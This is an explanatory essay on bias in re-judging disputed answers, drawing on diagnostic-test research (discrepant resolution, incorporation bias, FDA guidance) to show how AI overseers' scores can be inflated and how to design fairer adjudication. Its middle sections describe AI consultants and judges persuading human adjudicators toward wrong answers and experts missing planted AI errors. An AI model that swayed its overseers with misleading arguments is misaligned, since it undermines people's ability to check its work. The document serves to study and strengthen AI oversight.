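Discrepant resolution ignores the last row, where PCR found two apparent infections that both EIA and culture had missed. Alonzo and Pepe propose a composite reference standard that includes them. A specimen counts as infected if either culture or PCR is positive, whatever EIA reported, so

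sensitivity = (*n*₊₊ + *n*₊₋₊) / (*n*₊₊ + *n*₊₋₊ + *n*₋₊ + *n*₋₋₊).

This gives 24 of 29, or 82.8%, down from 92.3% against culture alone. Most of the drop comes from the two infections that both tests missed. Adding only those would give 24 of 28, or 85.7%. The rest of the drop comes from one specimen that was positive by culture and negative by PCR, which the composite standard counts as infected.

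PCR could be wrong about the two extra infections, so 82.8% may not be the true sensitivity. But the estimate depends heavily on how many infections PCR finds among the 294 specimens. EIA's sensitivity under the composite standard would have been 88.9% if PCR had found none, and 66.7% if it had found nine, which is only 3% of the group. Specificity hardly depends on this number because so many specimens are uninfected. It would stay at about 98% even if half of the 294 were positive by PCR.

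### Why the figures can't fall

Because only the disagreements are retested, a resolver can turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. The number of infections credited to the new test therefore can't fall, and the number of misses can't rise. This means that sensitivity can't fall, and the same argument applies to specificity.

The figures from a real study follow this pattern. *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department* (2010) evaluates an in-house PCR test. After the researchers resolved the disputes, sensitivity rose from 93.6% to 94.5% and specificity from 88.6% to 93.6%. The share of positive results that were correct rose from 71.0% to 84.3%, and the share of negative results that were correct stayed at 98.0%.

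The resolver doesn't have to be accurate for this to happen. A coin toss would have given EIA a better result than PCR did. On average, it would overturn culture on 3.5 of the seven specimens that only EIA called positive and on 1.5 of the three that only culture did. EIA would then be credited with detecting 23.5 of 25 infections, or 94.0%. The figure with PCR as the resolver was lower, at 92.3%, because PCR confirmed two of the three infections that EIA had missed.

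When people re-judge only an AI overseer's "errors", its score cannot fall, so a rise is uninformative. The share of disputes the overseer won is more useful, because it can be compared with the half or so it would win if each dispute were decided by a coin flip.

### Which bias is smaller?

According to Alonzo and Pepe, papers by Hadgu, by Miller, and by Lipman and Astles used algebra and numerical examples to show that discrepant resolution overstates sensitivity and specificity even when the resolver is never wrong.

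Green and colleagues, also in 1998, found that an imperfect resolver can make the bias even larger, but that in some situations it is still smaller than the bias from using culture alone as the reference. They also found that discrepant resolution estimates specificity reasonably well and sensitivity poorly.

An example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are infected. Culture finds 70 of the infections and flags no healthy patients. A new test finds 90, including 63 of the 70 that culture finds, and wrongly flags 18 healthy patients. Suppose also that the resolver makes no mistakes.

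| | True value | Against culture | After discrepant resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.0% | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| Specificity | 98.0% | 95.2% | 98.0% |

Culture misses 27 real infections that the new test detects, so they count as false alarms and make the new test's specificity look too low. The resolver corrects all 27, which makes specificity almost exactly right. But this also adds the 27 to the sensitivity calculation without adding the three infections that both tests missed, so sensitivity, which was correct before, becomes too high.

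Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, disputes even the claim that the method's estimates of specificity have little bias, and calls the method "unscientific". Hadgu objects partly on principle, because the new test should have no part in deciding which patients are truly infected. Alonzo and Pepe agree that the standard must be independent of the test. They add that discrepant resolution makes it unclear what the resulting sensitivity measures, since the new test's results affect which patients count as infected.

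They also report that some researchers kept using discrepant analysis because they knew culture was wrong about some patients and thought a biased correction was better than none. Subtil and colleagues describe the later literature as overwhelmingly critical, but they were surprised to find from their own algebra that discrepant analysis is the preferable method in some scenarios.

For two-option questions and a perfect adjudicator, it is easy to work out when the correction helps. Before any re-judging, an overseer's score equals its accuracy minus the share of correct dissents, *c*, plus the share of mistakes it shares with the key, *m*. Re-judging its disputes gives it credit for every correct dissent but leaves the shared mistakes alone, so

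revised score = accuracy + *m*.

The original score is off by the difference between *c* and *m*, and the revised score is off by *m*. Re-judging therefore makes the score more accurate only when *c* is more than twice *m*, meaning the overseer is right on more than two-thirds of the questions with a wrong key. If the overseer repeats most of the key's mistakes, re-judging makes its score less accurate.

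Discrepant resolution can be quite useful in tests where overseers look for flaws. In the chlamydia data, 24 of EIA's 27 positive results count as correct under both discrepant resolution and the composite standard. Alonzo and Pepe accept that discrepant resolution, the cheaper method, is enough if a study needs only that share. Similarly, if experts sometimes overlook bugs in a program but rarely report imaginary ones, a researcher can re-judge only the bugs that an AI reviewer reported and the experts didn't. The researcher can then estimate what share of the AI's reports are correct, but not what share of all the bugs the AI found, because nobody has looked for the bugs that both the AI and the experts missed.

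### The FDA's advice and what researchers do

The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical tests, sided with the critics. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which is not legally binding, calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution" and points out that even resolving the disagreements by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. The agency advises companies not to present a table revised in this way or calculate sensitivity or specificity from one. Companies that retest the disputed cases should report the retest results separately, leave the original comparison unchanged, and describe its figures as agreement with the old test, not as sensitivity and specificity.

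The FDA gives an example with 220 patients whose true condition is known. The revised column below follows from the FDA's table of resolved results.

| | True value | Agreement with the old test | After discrepant resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 96.4% | 95.9% | 99.5% |
| Sensitivity | 86.3% | 90.9% | 97.8% |
| Specificity | 99.4% | 97.2% | 100% |

Specificity moves closer to the truth, as Green and colleagues would expect, but sensitivity goes from 4.6 to 11.5 points too high. Six infected patients had tested negative on both tests, so nobody retested them. The agency holds that, to get unbiased figures, the laboratory must use the best available method as the resolver and also apply it to at least some of the patients on whom the two tests agree.

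*Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay* (Higgins, Lombos and colleagues, 2009), published two years after this advice, reported revised figures for a commercial PCR test for two bacteria that cause pneumonia. For *Chlamydophila pneumoniae*, the new test was positive for 10 of the 11 specimens that an older PCR test had found positive (91%) and negative for 45 of the 47 it had found negative (96%). After a third PCR test settled the disagreements, the paper reported 14 of 14 positives and 43 of 43 negatives, or 100% for both. Two of the 14 positives appear to have come from specimens originally collected to look for the other bacterium.

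They ran the third test on every specimen, including those on which the first two agreed, so it could have exposed mistakes the first two shared. But they accepted any result that two of the three tests supported, and the test under evaluation was one of the three. If the new test and the old one agree, their result already has a majority, and the third test can't change it. A best-of-three vote that includes the method being evaluated therefore gives the same result as retesting only the disagreements.

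The results for the other bacterium, *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, show the danger of a resolver that makes the same mistakes as the test. Four specimens had grown the bacterium in culture but were negative by both PCR tests. Higgins and colleagues think the bacterial DNA had probably broken down during repeated thawing and up to ten years in a freezer. If so, the culture results were right, and both PCR tests failed for the same reason. But the two PCR tests outvoted culture, which raised the reported sensitivity from 95% to 100%. The new test might well have detected the bacterium in fresh specimens, but the vote isn't evidence of that.

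Two later studies kept their original figures. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) reports further PCR tests on disputed specimens but doesn't use them to recalculate performance. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, Tai, Chung and colleagues (2026) compared a new 22-target respiratory panel with an established one on 1,482 specimens. An independent laboratory retested the disputed specimens with a third panel, without knowing the earlier results. Tai and colleagues reported the retest results but didn't use them to reclassify any specimens or decide which panel had been wrong, reasoning that a test applied only to the disputed specimens couldn't serve as a reference standard.

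The problem persists. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* (2024) still gives discrepant testing as an example of how studies introduce bias. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)* (2019), a systematic review of chlamydia and gonorrhea tests, includes comments on discrepant analysis in its table of studies.

### Rescoring the two protocols

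In the earlier comparison, protocol A imitated experts and protocol B checked evidence. Suppose an adjudicator who is never wrong rules only on the 200 questions, out of 1,000, where at least one protocol disagreed with the key. This corrects 64 of the key's 80 wrong answers and leaves the 16 that both protocols matched.

An evaluator could then credit each protocol with the disputes decided in its favor. This would raise A's score by 8 points, from 900 to 908, and B's by 64, from 826 to 890. Or the evaluator could put all 64 corrections into one key and score both protocols against it.

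| | A | B | B's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original key | 90.0% | 82.6% | −7.4 |
| Each credited with its own upheld dissents | 90.8% | 89.0% | −1.8 |
| One corrected key for both | 85.2% | 89.0% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy | 83.6% | 87.4% | 3.8 |

Crediting each protocol only for its own correct disagreements still ranks A first, although B is more accurate. Re-judging B's disagreements showed that the key was wrong on 56 questions where A had matched it, but A still gets credit for those answers. Each protocol's score is its accuracy plus the percentage of questions on which it repeated the key's mistakes. This adds 7.2 percentage points to A's score and only 1.6 to B's, because A repeated more of those mistakes.

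Evaluators can easily make this mistake without noticing. It happens when separate teams each re-judge their own system's errors and a reader then compares the published figures. It also happens when a company re-judges its new model's errors but quotes an older model's score against the original key, although in that case only the new model gets credit for correctly disagreeing with the key.

With one corrected key, B leads by 3.8 points, which matches its lead in accuracy. Both protocols' scores are 1.6 points too high, because both get credit for the 16 mistakes they share with the key. An evaluator can rely on the comparison to choose between the protocols, but one deciding whether B is accurate enough to use at all would believe that it errs on 11.0% of questions when it errs on 12.6%.

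To measure the lead correctly, the evaluator has to re-judge the disputes of every protocol in the comparison. Suppose a third protocol, C, is as accurate as B and is right on all 80 questions where the original key is wrong. If the evaluator scores C against the corrected key without re-judging its disputes, C gets 85.8% and appears 3.2 points worse than B. This is because the corrected key is still wrong on 16 questions, and on each of them B gets a point and C doesn't. Once the adjudicator rules on C's disputes too, the key has no mistakes left, and B and C tie at 87.4%.

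### Why agreed items don't affect the difference

Questions on which two overseers agree can't affect the difference in their accuracy, so the 3.8-point lead in the example isn't a coincidence. For each question, let *a* be 1 if A is right and 0 if A is wrong, and define *b* the same way for B. B's lead in accuracy is the average of *b* − *a* over all the questions. If A and B give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so *b* − *a* is zero, whatever the right answer is and however many options the question has.

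If A and B give different answers, at least one disagrees with the key. Re-judging every question where either disagrees with the key therefore covers every question that matters to the comparison.

An adjudicator who only had to compare protocols A and B could ignore the key and rule on just the 126 of the 200 disputed questions where their answers differ. On the other 74, they give the same answer, which disagrees with the key. Of the 126, B is right on 82 and A on 44, and the difference of 38 in 1,000 is B's 3.8-point lead. The standard error of the lead would be about 1.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A random sample of all the questions could also show which protocol is more accurate, but a sample of 200 would contain only about 25 questions on which A and B differ.

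This seems to contradict the FDA, which states that resolving disputes with a reference standard can show which of two tests is right more often, "but you cannot quantify how much more". In the FDA's own example, however, the difference in the number of correct results can be calculated. The new and old tests disagreed on nine of 220 patients, and the reference standard agreed with the new test on eight and with the old test on one, so the new test was correct for seven more patients. The full data confirm this, since the new test was correct for 212 patients and the old one for 205.

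But the FDA is mainly concerned with sensitivity and specificity, and re-testing only the disputed patients is not enough to calculate those. Among the nine disputed patients, the new test found five infections that the old one missed, and the old test found one that the new one missed. The difference in sensitivity is therefore four divided by the total number of infected patients. The revised table has 46 infected patients, which gives a difference of 8.7 points, but 51 patients were actually infected, so the correct difference is 7.8 points. The other five infected patients can be found only by re-testing those on whom the two tests agreed.

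The FDA also notes that the disputes can't show the relative size of the difference. In its example, the old test gave wrong results for 15 patients and the new one for eight, a ratio of less than two. Seven of those mistakes were shared, so counting only the disputes leaves eight mistakes against one and might suggest a ratio of eight. In the two-protocol example, B's error rate is 23% lower than A's, but the corrected key makes it look 26% lower. An evaluator can therefore report the lead in percentage points but shouldn't claim that one protocol makes some fraction of the other's errors.

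The 3.8-point lead was measured on these 1,000 questions, and a test with fewer wrong keys or harder sound questions could give a different lead.

### When the adjudicator makes mistakes

The proof helps only if the adjudicator can tell which overseer is right. Suppose the adjudicator tosses a coin for each of the 200 disputed questions, and the evaluator scores both protocols against the resulting key. Both protocols keep credit for the 800 questions on which they both matched the original key. On average, each also gets credit for 37 of the 74 questions on which both disagreed with that key, and for 63 of the 126 on which they differed from each other. Both therefore have an expected score of 90.0%, which raises B's score by 7.4 percentage points, leaves A's unchanged, and erases the real difference between them.

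Most adjudicators are better than a coin. If the adjudicator is right with the same probability *q* on every two-option dispute, the expected lead is

measured lead = (2*q* − 1) × true lead.

An adjudicator who is right 90% of the time would find an average lead of 3.0 points instead of 3.8. Random mistakes shrink the lead but don't reverse it on average, as long as the adjudicator is right more than half the time.

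An adjudicator's mistakes can reverse the ranking of A and B if they follow a pattern. Of the 126 questions on which A and B differ, 56 have a wrong key that A matched and B didn't. Suppose the adjudicator learned from the same textbooks as the experts who wrote the key, and upholds the wrong answer on 20 of those 56 while getting the other 106 questions right. A then wins 64 of the 126 questions and B wins 62. If the adjudicator were right equally often, about 84% of the time, but made random mistakes, B would still lead by 2.6 points on average.

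## When the tested overseer influences the adjudicator

An adjudicator can make mistakes unrelated to the overseers under test. But if the adjudicator reads an overseer's argument, or just learns which answer it gave, the ruling may partly reflect the overseer's opinion, and the overseer then gets credit for agreeing with itself. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias. It can occur even when the adjudicator reviews every item, not only the disputed ones.

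### What counts as incorporation bias

*Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) uses the term "incorporation bias" for studies in which the decision about who is ill depends partly on the test under evaluation. This makes both sensitivity and specificity appear higher than they are. Sometimes the test is part of the definition of the illness. One study measured how well troponin T, a blood protein, predicted serious heart events, including heart attacks, which the researchers defined by raised troponin T.

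Kohn and colleagues also count cases where the experts making the diagnosis can see the test result. In a study of a blood test for heart failure, two cardiologists diagnosed each patient from the medical records without seeing the blood test result, but they did see the chest X-rays. The study then reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure, which mostly shows that the cardiologists relied on the X-ray.

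*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021) calls this second problem diagnostic review bias and notes that a positive test may make experts search a scan harder for signs of disease. Similarly, an adjudicator who hears that an AI found a flaw in a proof may check that proof more carefully than one the AI accepted. The flaw may be real, but the adjudicator is less likely to find flaws the AI missed in the proofs it accepted.

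The concern goes back at least to 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* that a test can look better than it is unless researchers establish the true diagnosis independently. Many studies still don't do this. In *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) reviewed 81 studies in which a panel of experts made the final diagnosis. In 23 of them, the panel couldn't see the tested method's result. In 21, it saw all the patient data, and another 28 didn't report whether it saw everything. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)* rated eight of its nine studies at high risk of bias because their definition of infection was unclear or included the kind of specimen being evaluated.

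### A vote that includes the tested method

Pryce, Haygarth and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, compared a new PCR test for respiratory viruses, RespiV, with an established one, BioFire, on 2,000 swabs. For four of the viruses, they retested disputed samples with a third test, Xpert. They counted a virus as present if two of the three tests detected it, and scored both RespiV and BioFire against that consensus.

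RespiV's result therefore counted as a vote in the standard used to score it. As in the pneumonia study by Higgins and colleagues, the vote gave the same result as re-judging only the disagreements. The researchers didn't run Xpert when RespiV and BioFire agreed.

RespiV and BioFire disagreed on 64 of 8,000 results. Xpert, the third test, matched RespiV on 30 of these and BioFire on 34. RespiV and BioFire agreed with each other on 99.2% of results, but each agreed with the consensus on 99.6%. RespiV detected 92.0% of positives when BioFire was the standard and 97.7% when the consensus was. Pryce and colleagues consider the third test a strength, and say that earlier studies without one couldn't accurately assess true positives and true negatives. But their consensus can't reveal an infection that both RespiV and BioFire missed.

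A vote can also go against the tested method when the method is right. RespiV found influenza A in 14 samples where the consensus was negative. The researchers sequenced the genetic material that RespiV had copied from those samples, and all 14 sequences came from influenza A. The sequences included five different versions, which makes contamination less likely, though the researchers can't exclude it. They think that the samples contained very little virus and that it broke down in storage before the Xpert test. If all 14 infections were real, BioFire detected 70 of 84 influenza A infections (83%), rather than 70 of 70 as the consensus indicated.

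The sequencing evidence came from the tested method itself. It rules out misidentification of something else as influenza A, but not contamination with virus from other samples. Similarly, an adjudicator who checks an overseer's quotations may find them accurate, but the overseer chose which passages to quote.

### How an overseer's opinion reaches the adjudicator

In an oversight test, the adjudicator may read the overseer's argument, as the Topic Authorities did when they ruled on appeals in 2009. A good argument can persuade the adjudicator to accept a wrong answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Khan and colleagues in which a single AI consultant argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Judges agreed with stronger consultants more often, and so became less accurate.

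The overseer's verdict alone can also influence the adjudicator, and hiding it takes care. An adjudicator who sees the key's answer to a two-option question and knows that only disputed questions come up for review can infer that the overseer chose the other answer. Li and colleagues avoided this by hiding the labels as well as the AI judges' verdicts, and by mixing in some undisputed items. Even then, an adjudicator who knows the AI well may guess what it said. Recchia and colleagues call this an "implicit consultancy effect".

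An adjudicator may also ask an AI assistant for help. If the assistant runs on the same model as the overseer, it will probably give the same verdict as the overseer, and the adjudicator may mistake this for independent confirmation. Li and colleagues did not let their annotator use an AI assistant.

If the adjudicator is an AI model, it may have the same weaknesses as the overseer, which then gets credit for mistakes that the two share. This isn't strictly incorporation bias, because the adjudicator never uses the overseer's output. Blinding doesn't help, because the adjudicator makes those mistakes on its own. Even an independent reference standard can be inaccurate. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026) gives the example of an AI that looks for disease around the roots of teeth on ordinary X-rays. Experts can check it against a 3D scan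 without seeing the X-ray, but the scan detects only about 90% of the disease that shows up in tissue.

The opposite bias can arise if the key's author rules on the disputes. Authors may be reluctant to admit a mistake, or may repeat the reasoning that led to it. Either way, overseers lose points for correct disagreement. The evidence for this is thin. Scale AI, one of the organizers of *Humanity's Last Exam*, found fewer faulty chemistry and biology answers in it than the outside nonprofit FutureHouse did. Scale AI had a reason to find few errors, but the gap could also arise because FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools, had a reason to find many, or because the two defined errors differently.

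Authors can change their minds, at least when they don't see their earlier answers. Grossman reversed three of ten rulings from the 2009 legal search contest when judging the documents again blind, though these were among the most doubtful.

### How people judge after seeing an AI's verdict

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether experts notice when an AI judge is wrong. Their system, *EduPanel*, scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts first scored twelve videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away. They analyzed 26 of these planted errors, all of which the experts could have checked against the video.

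Although the instructions warned the experts that the AI assistant could be wrong, they caught only 44% of the planted errors. An error counted as caught if the expert rated their agreement with the AI's score at 1 or 2 out of 5. The experts gave equally low ratings to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

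An expert who misses an error doesn't necessarily adopt it. The study's "misdirection rate" of 17% is the share of revised ratings on items with planted errors that moved toward the planted score and away from the correct one, not the share of planted errors that misled an expert. The experts revised 21% of their 312 ratings on those items, or about 66, so about 11 ratings were misdirected, less than 4% of the 312. The study also reports that experts constructively adopted 16% of the AI's correct scores. Unlike the misdirection rate, that figure is a share of all 960 ratings on the items the AI scored correctly, including ratings that nobody revised.

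The experts' own earlier scores probably protected them. An adjudicator who sees the AI's verdict first has no earlier score to fall back on.

The study also shows how AI comments can affect an answer key. One researcher set the correct scores after reading the experts' blind scores, their discussion and comments from the main version of EduPanel, which uses Google's Gemini. Dong and colleagues also ran a version that uses GPT, and compared both versions with an average of the experts' blind scores. The table gives each version's average error in points.

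| Version of EduPanel | Error against the researcher's key | Error against blind scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| GPT | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The two versions are about equally good when measured against the blind scores, but the Gemini version looks far better against the key that the researcher set after reading its comments.

Some of the AI's advantage may be deserved. The answer key differs from the AI's scores on 47% of items, so the researcher didn't just copy them. A video about cell division also placed DNA copying in the wrong phase, and the AI caught the mistake. All twelve experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge.

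But if the AI's comments had only led the researcher to correct mistakes, the GPT version's error would probably have fallen too. Instead, it rose. Bias may not be the reason, because averages avoid extreme scores, so it is often easier to stay close to an average than to one person's verdicts. The experts' own blind scores were also further from the researcher's key. The figures therefore don't show how much of the Gemini version's lead is bias. Dong and colleagues treat the comparison with the blind scores as the main one and recommend that adjudicators in future studies not see the AI's comments.

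The choice of key also affects how much the AI seems to help. After the experts saw the AI's comments, their average error fell by 0.14 points measured against the researcher's key, but by 0.05 to 0.10 against four keys based only on blind scores. The researcher had read the same comments, so if a comment misled both the researcher and the experts, the experts' mistake would count as an improvement under the researcher's key.

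### Research doesn't always help

Time to investigate might help an adjudicator see through a wrong answer. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers answer 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants estimated how likely each option was, saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions. For half of the participants, the AI also wrote a list of points to research.

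After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of a later group who earned $15 for each correct answer. Participants moved further toward the AI's answer when it was right, so they weren't accepting it blindly. But their final accuracy was 74% without the list and 73% with it, no better than if they had accepted every answer from the AI. A separate group of ten people with no AI help also averaged 73%, and two of them did better than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment.

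Recchia and colleagues think that participants became too confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. Another possibility is that the online material was misleading. The AI may have learned some of its wrong answers from the same sources, so careful research could lead people to the same mistakes. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it didn't randomly assign anyone to research the questions without seeing the AI's answer. Hiding the answer from an adjudicator would help only if the first explanation is right.

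Showing arguments for both sides may help a little. In another experiment in the same paper, 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5, which had earlier answered one of the four wrong. Half first read AI-written arguments for both options, and this group moved less toward GPT-3.5's answer. Someone who began undecided would on average have ended up about 74% confident in that answer after reading both arguments, compared with 83% without them. Those who read the arguments were also more accurate when GPT-3.5 was wrong, but the arguments had no significant benefit overall.

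Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the data from Bowman and colleagues' chat experiments, in which people with an AI assistant did better than either the people or the AI alone. If people had achieved this by questioning the AI closely, they should have done better in longer conversations. On MMLU they did worse, sending an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. In a second set of data from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On the QuALITY reading test, the number of messages made no clear difference.

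The reanalysis suggests that many participants answered MMLU questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the AI. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the AI alone, because each can answer some questions that the other can't. But it doesn't require anyone to recognize a wrong answer from the AI, and it will help less as AI models become able to answer more of the questions their users can. The message counts are weak evidence that participants used this strategy, because people may send more messages about hard questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong.

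### The effect on protocols A and B

An adjudicator might do the same thing, ruling on the questions they understand and accepting the overseer's answer on the rest. Suppose protocols A and B are again scored against one corrected key. B disagreed with the original key on 174 questions and was wrong on 110 of them. Suppose also that the adjudicator knows the answer to 88 of those 110 but accepts B's wrong answer on the other 22.

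B gains one point on each of the 22 questions. A had given the same wrong answer as B on 66 of the 110 questions and the right answer on the other 44. If the 22 questions are split between these two groups in the same proportion, A gains about 13 points and loses about 9, and B's lead grows from 3.8 to about 5.6 percentage points.

| Adjudicator | A | B | B's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 85.2% | 89.0% | 3.8 |
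| Accepts a fifth of B's mistaken dissents | 85.6% | 91.2% | 5.6 |
| Always sides with B | 87.4% | 100.0% | 12.6 |
| Rejects half of the correct dissents | 87.6% | 85.8% | −1.8 |

An adjudicator who always sides with B gives B a score of 100%, however bad B's answers are. A's score then measures only how often A agrees with B.

The last row could describe an author who defends the key. B correctly disagreed with the key on 64 questions, including all 8 that A correctly disagreed on. If the author wrongly upholds the key on half of the 64, again spread evenly, A moves into first place.

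A would also benefit if the adjudicator heard only A's arguments. Twenty wrong rulings in A's favor on questions where A and B differ would be enough to put A ahead, as in the earlier example of an adjudicator who learned from the same textbooks as the experts.

### Whether to show the adjudicator the arguments

Hiding all the arguments from the adjudicator can also lead to the outcome in the last row of the table, because an expert working alone may overlook the same things as the experts who wrote the key. In the video about cell division, twelve experts missed a mistake that the AI pointed out. The same could easily happen with a gap in a long proof or a bug in a large program. Once someone points to the faulty line, the adjudicator may be able to confirm the bug in a few minutes.

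Medical researchers face the same choice. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)* (2014), the protocol for a trial of two kinds of scan, explains that a panel may overestimate the scans' importance if it sees them and misdiagnose patients if it doesn't.

The risk of showing the adjudicator the overseer's argument depends largely on whether the adjudicator can check it. If an overseer cites a statute or points to a step in a calculation, the adjudicator can look it up or redo the step. If it argues that one research proposal is more important than another, the adjudicator can check little and may respond mainly to how well the overseer argues. Deciding whether to show the argument also gets harder as overseers improve. A blind adjudicator will reject more of their correct dissents, but better overseers will probably also be more persuasive when they are wrong.

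One compromise is for the adjudicator to rule twice, first without the overseer's arguments and then with them, and to record both verdicts. Two of the 81 studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed did this with the tested method's results. The *METRIC* researchers considered a staged approach but decided it would take too much time and too many people in such a large trial. *Streamlining staging of lung and colorectal cancer with whole body MRI* (2017) describes two trials that use a less demanding method. The panels discuss all the scans, and the researchers record what each scan showed so that they can estimate the bias afterwards.

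Suppose an adjudicator gives two sets of verdicts, one blind and one after reading B's arguments. Working blind, the adjudicator rejects half of the 64 correct dissents but none of the key's correct answers. After reading the arguments, the adjudicator accepts all 64, along with 22 of B's mistaken dissents. The first verdicts put A ahead by 1.8 points, and the second put B ahead by 5.6. B's true lead is 3.8 points. The adjudicator changes the verdict on 54 questions, correctly on 32 and wrongly on 22. An evaluator could see from the records that the result depends heavily on B's arguments, but not which changes were right.

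The true lead won't always fall between the two results. If the adjudicator already shares some of B's mistaken beliefs, both sets of verdicts may favor B.

Recording a first verdict also doesn't ensure that people will stand by it. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment gave an estimate before they saw the AI's answer, but still moved toward that answer when it was wrong. The experts who used EduPanel rarely changed their scores. One likely reason is that the experts had already watched the videos and scored them carefully, while the freelancers hadn't yet researched the questions when they gave their first estimate. The two studies differ in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that adjudicators should do their own research before giving a first verdict.

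An adjudicator can also be too reluctant to change a ruling. One who hardly ever does so will reject most of the correct dissents they wrongly rejected the first time, even after reading a good argument for them.

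## How to re-judge disputes with less bias

Evaluators can avoid most of the bias in re-judging by carefully choosing which items to re-judge, what to show the adjudicator and how to use the rulings. These choices can't remove the adjudicator's own mistakes, which matter most when the overseers are better than the experts available to check them.

### A procedure in seven steps

1. Write down the rules before anyone sees a score.
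2. Collect every item on which at least one protocol disagrees with the key.
3. Mix in a random sample of the agreed items.
4. Hide the key's answer, every protocol's verdict and the reason each item is in the pile.
5. Let the adjudicator answer "both defensible" or "cannot tell".
6. Put all the rulings into one revised key and apply it to every protocol.
7. Publish the original scores, the revised scores and the individual rulings.

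Evaluators should set the rules for re-judging before they see provisional scores, because otherwise they can keep re-judging until their preferred protocol leads. The rules should specify who adjudicates, how many undisputed items to sample and how to score items that remain undecided. The FDA similarly advises researchers who have to construct a reference standard to do so independently of the new test's results, ideally before collecting any specimens.

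The evaluator should also report any departures from the plan. Li and colleagues froze their protocol before annotation began and published it with a log of amendments, one of which replaced the planned second human annotator with a model. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which tests AI judges on invented applications to an electricity company, reports a smaller change. Its annotators were supposed to discuss their disagreements before an adjudicator ruled, but the researchers dropped the discussion to save time.

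Pooling the disputes matters because each protocol exposes different mistakes in the key. In the earlier example of protocols A and B, with 1,000 questions and 80 wrong keys, an evaluator who re-judged only A's 100 disputes would find 8 wrong keys. Correcting those for both protocols would leave A with a false lead of 7.4 points. The *dicast* developers, whose program detects large structural changes in a genome, only partly pooled their disputes. They chose about 40% of the suspect benchmark entries for manual review because dicast's score contradicted the benchmark. The rest were the entries with the most extreme confidence scores from each method, taken 50 at a time. A benchmark error that only another method detected could easily have escaped review if that method gave it a less extreme confidence score.

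The agreed items let the evaluator estimate how many mistakes the protocols share with the key. They also keep the adjudicator from assuming that the key is in doubt, but only if there are enough of them. In Li and colleagues' audit, 163 of the 183 items were disputed, so an annotator who knew the proportions could have guessed that every item was disputed and been right 89% of the time. With equal numbers of disputed and agreed items, that guess would be right half the time.

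### What the adjudicator sees and may answer

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) shows what can go wrong without blinding. Two of its authors saw the original label and both tested models' reasons before re-judging items from tests of whether AI models can detect unsupported statements. If the two still disagreed after discussion, they went with the majority of five votes, which were the original label, the two models' answers and their own two answers. So whenever the two authors disagreed and both models' answers differed from the original label, the models' answer won three to two.

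Some reviews can't be blind, but a report can still state how much each review can prove. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI judges that check clinical notes, does this. In one review, a clinician settled disputes between judges without knowing which judge had said what, or whether a note was the original or an edited version, and the paper counts the result as a measurement. In another, the clinician could see why a panel had rejected an item, and the paper counts the result only as an endorsement. An evaluator whose adjudicator has to read an overseer's argument could label the rulings in the same way.

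"Both defensible" should be an allowed answer because forcing a choice on an ambiguous item can reward the wrong overseer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compared how well five commercial models judged whether comments were toxic. The judge that looked best under the usual method, which makes raters pick one answer, performed 34% worse than the judge they selected after allowing for ambiguity. People and models may settle ambiguous cases differently, so if most people call an ambiguous comment toxic, a judge that disagrees loses a point for an equally reasonable answer.

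Where both answers are defensible, the evaluator can give every protocol credit. A verdict of "cannot tell" needs different treatment, because one answer may well be wrong. The FDA suggests that researchers with equivocal test results calculate their figures twice, counting those results first as positive and then as negative. An evaluator can do the same with "cannot tell" questions.

Suppose A and B differ on 126 questions, and the adjudicator rules for B on 69, rules for A on 37, and can't decide the other 20. B leads by 32 questions. If A was right on all 20 undecided questions, B still leads by 12, or 1.2 points. If B was right on all 20, it leads by 52, or 5.2 points. B therefore ranks ahead of A however the undecided questions are resolved, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

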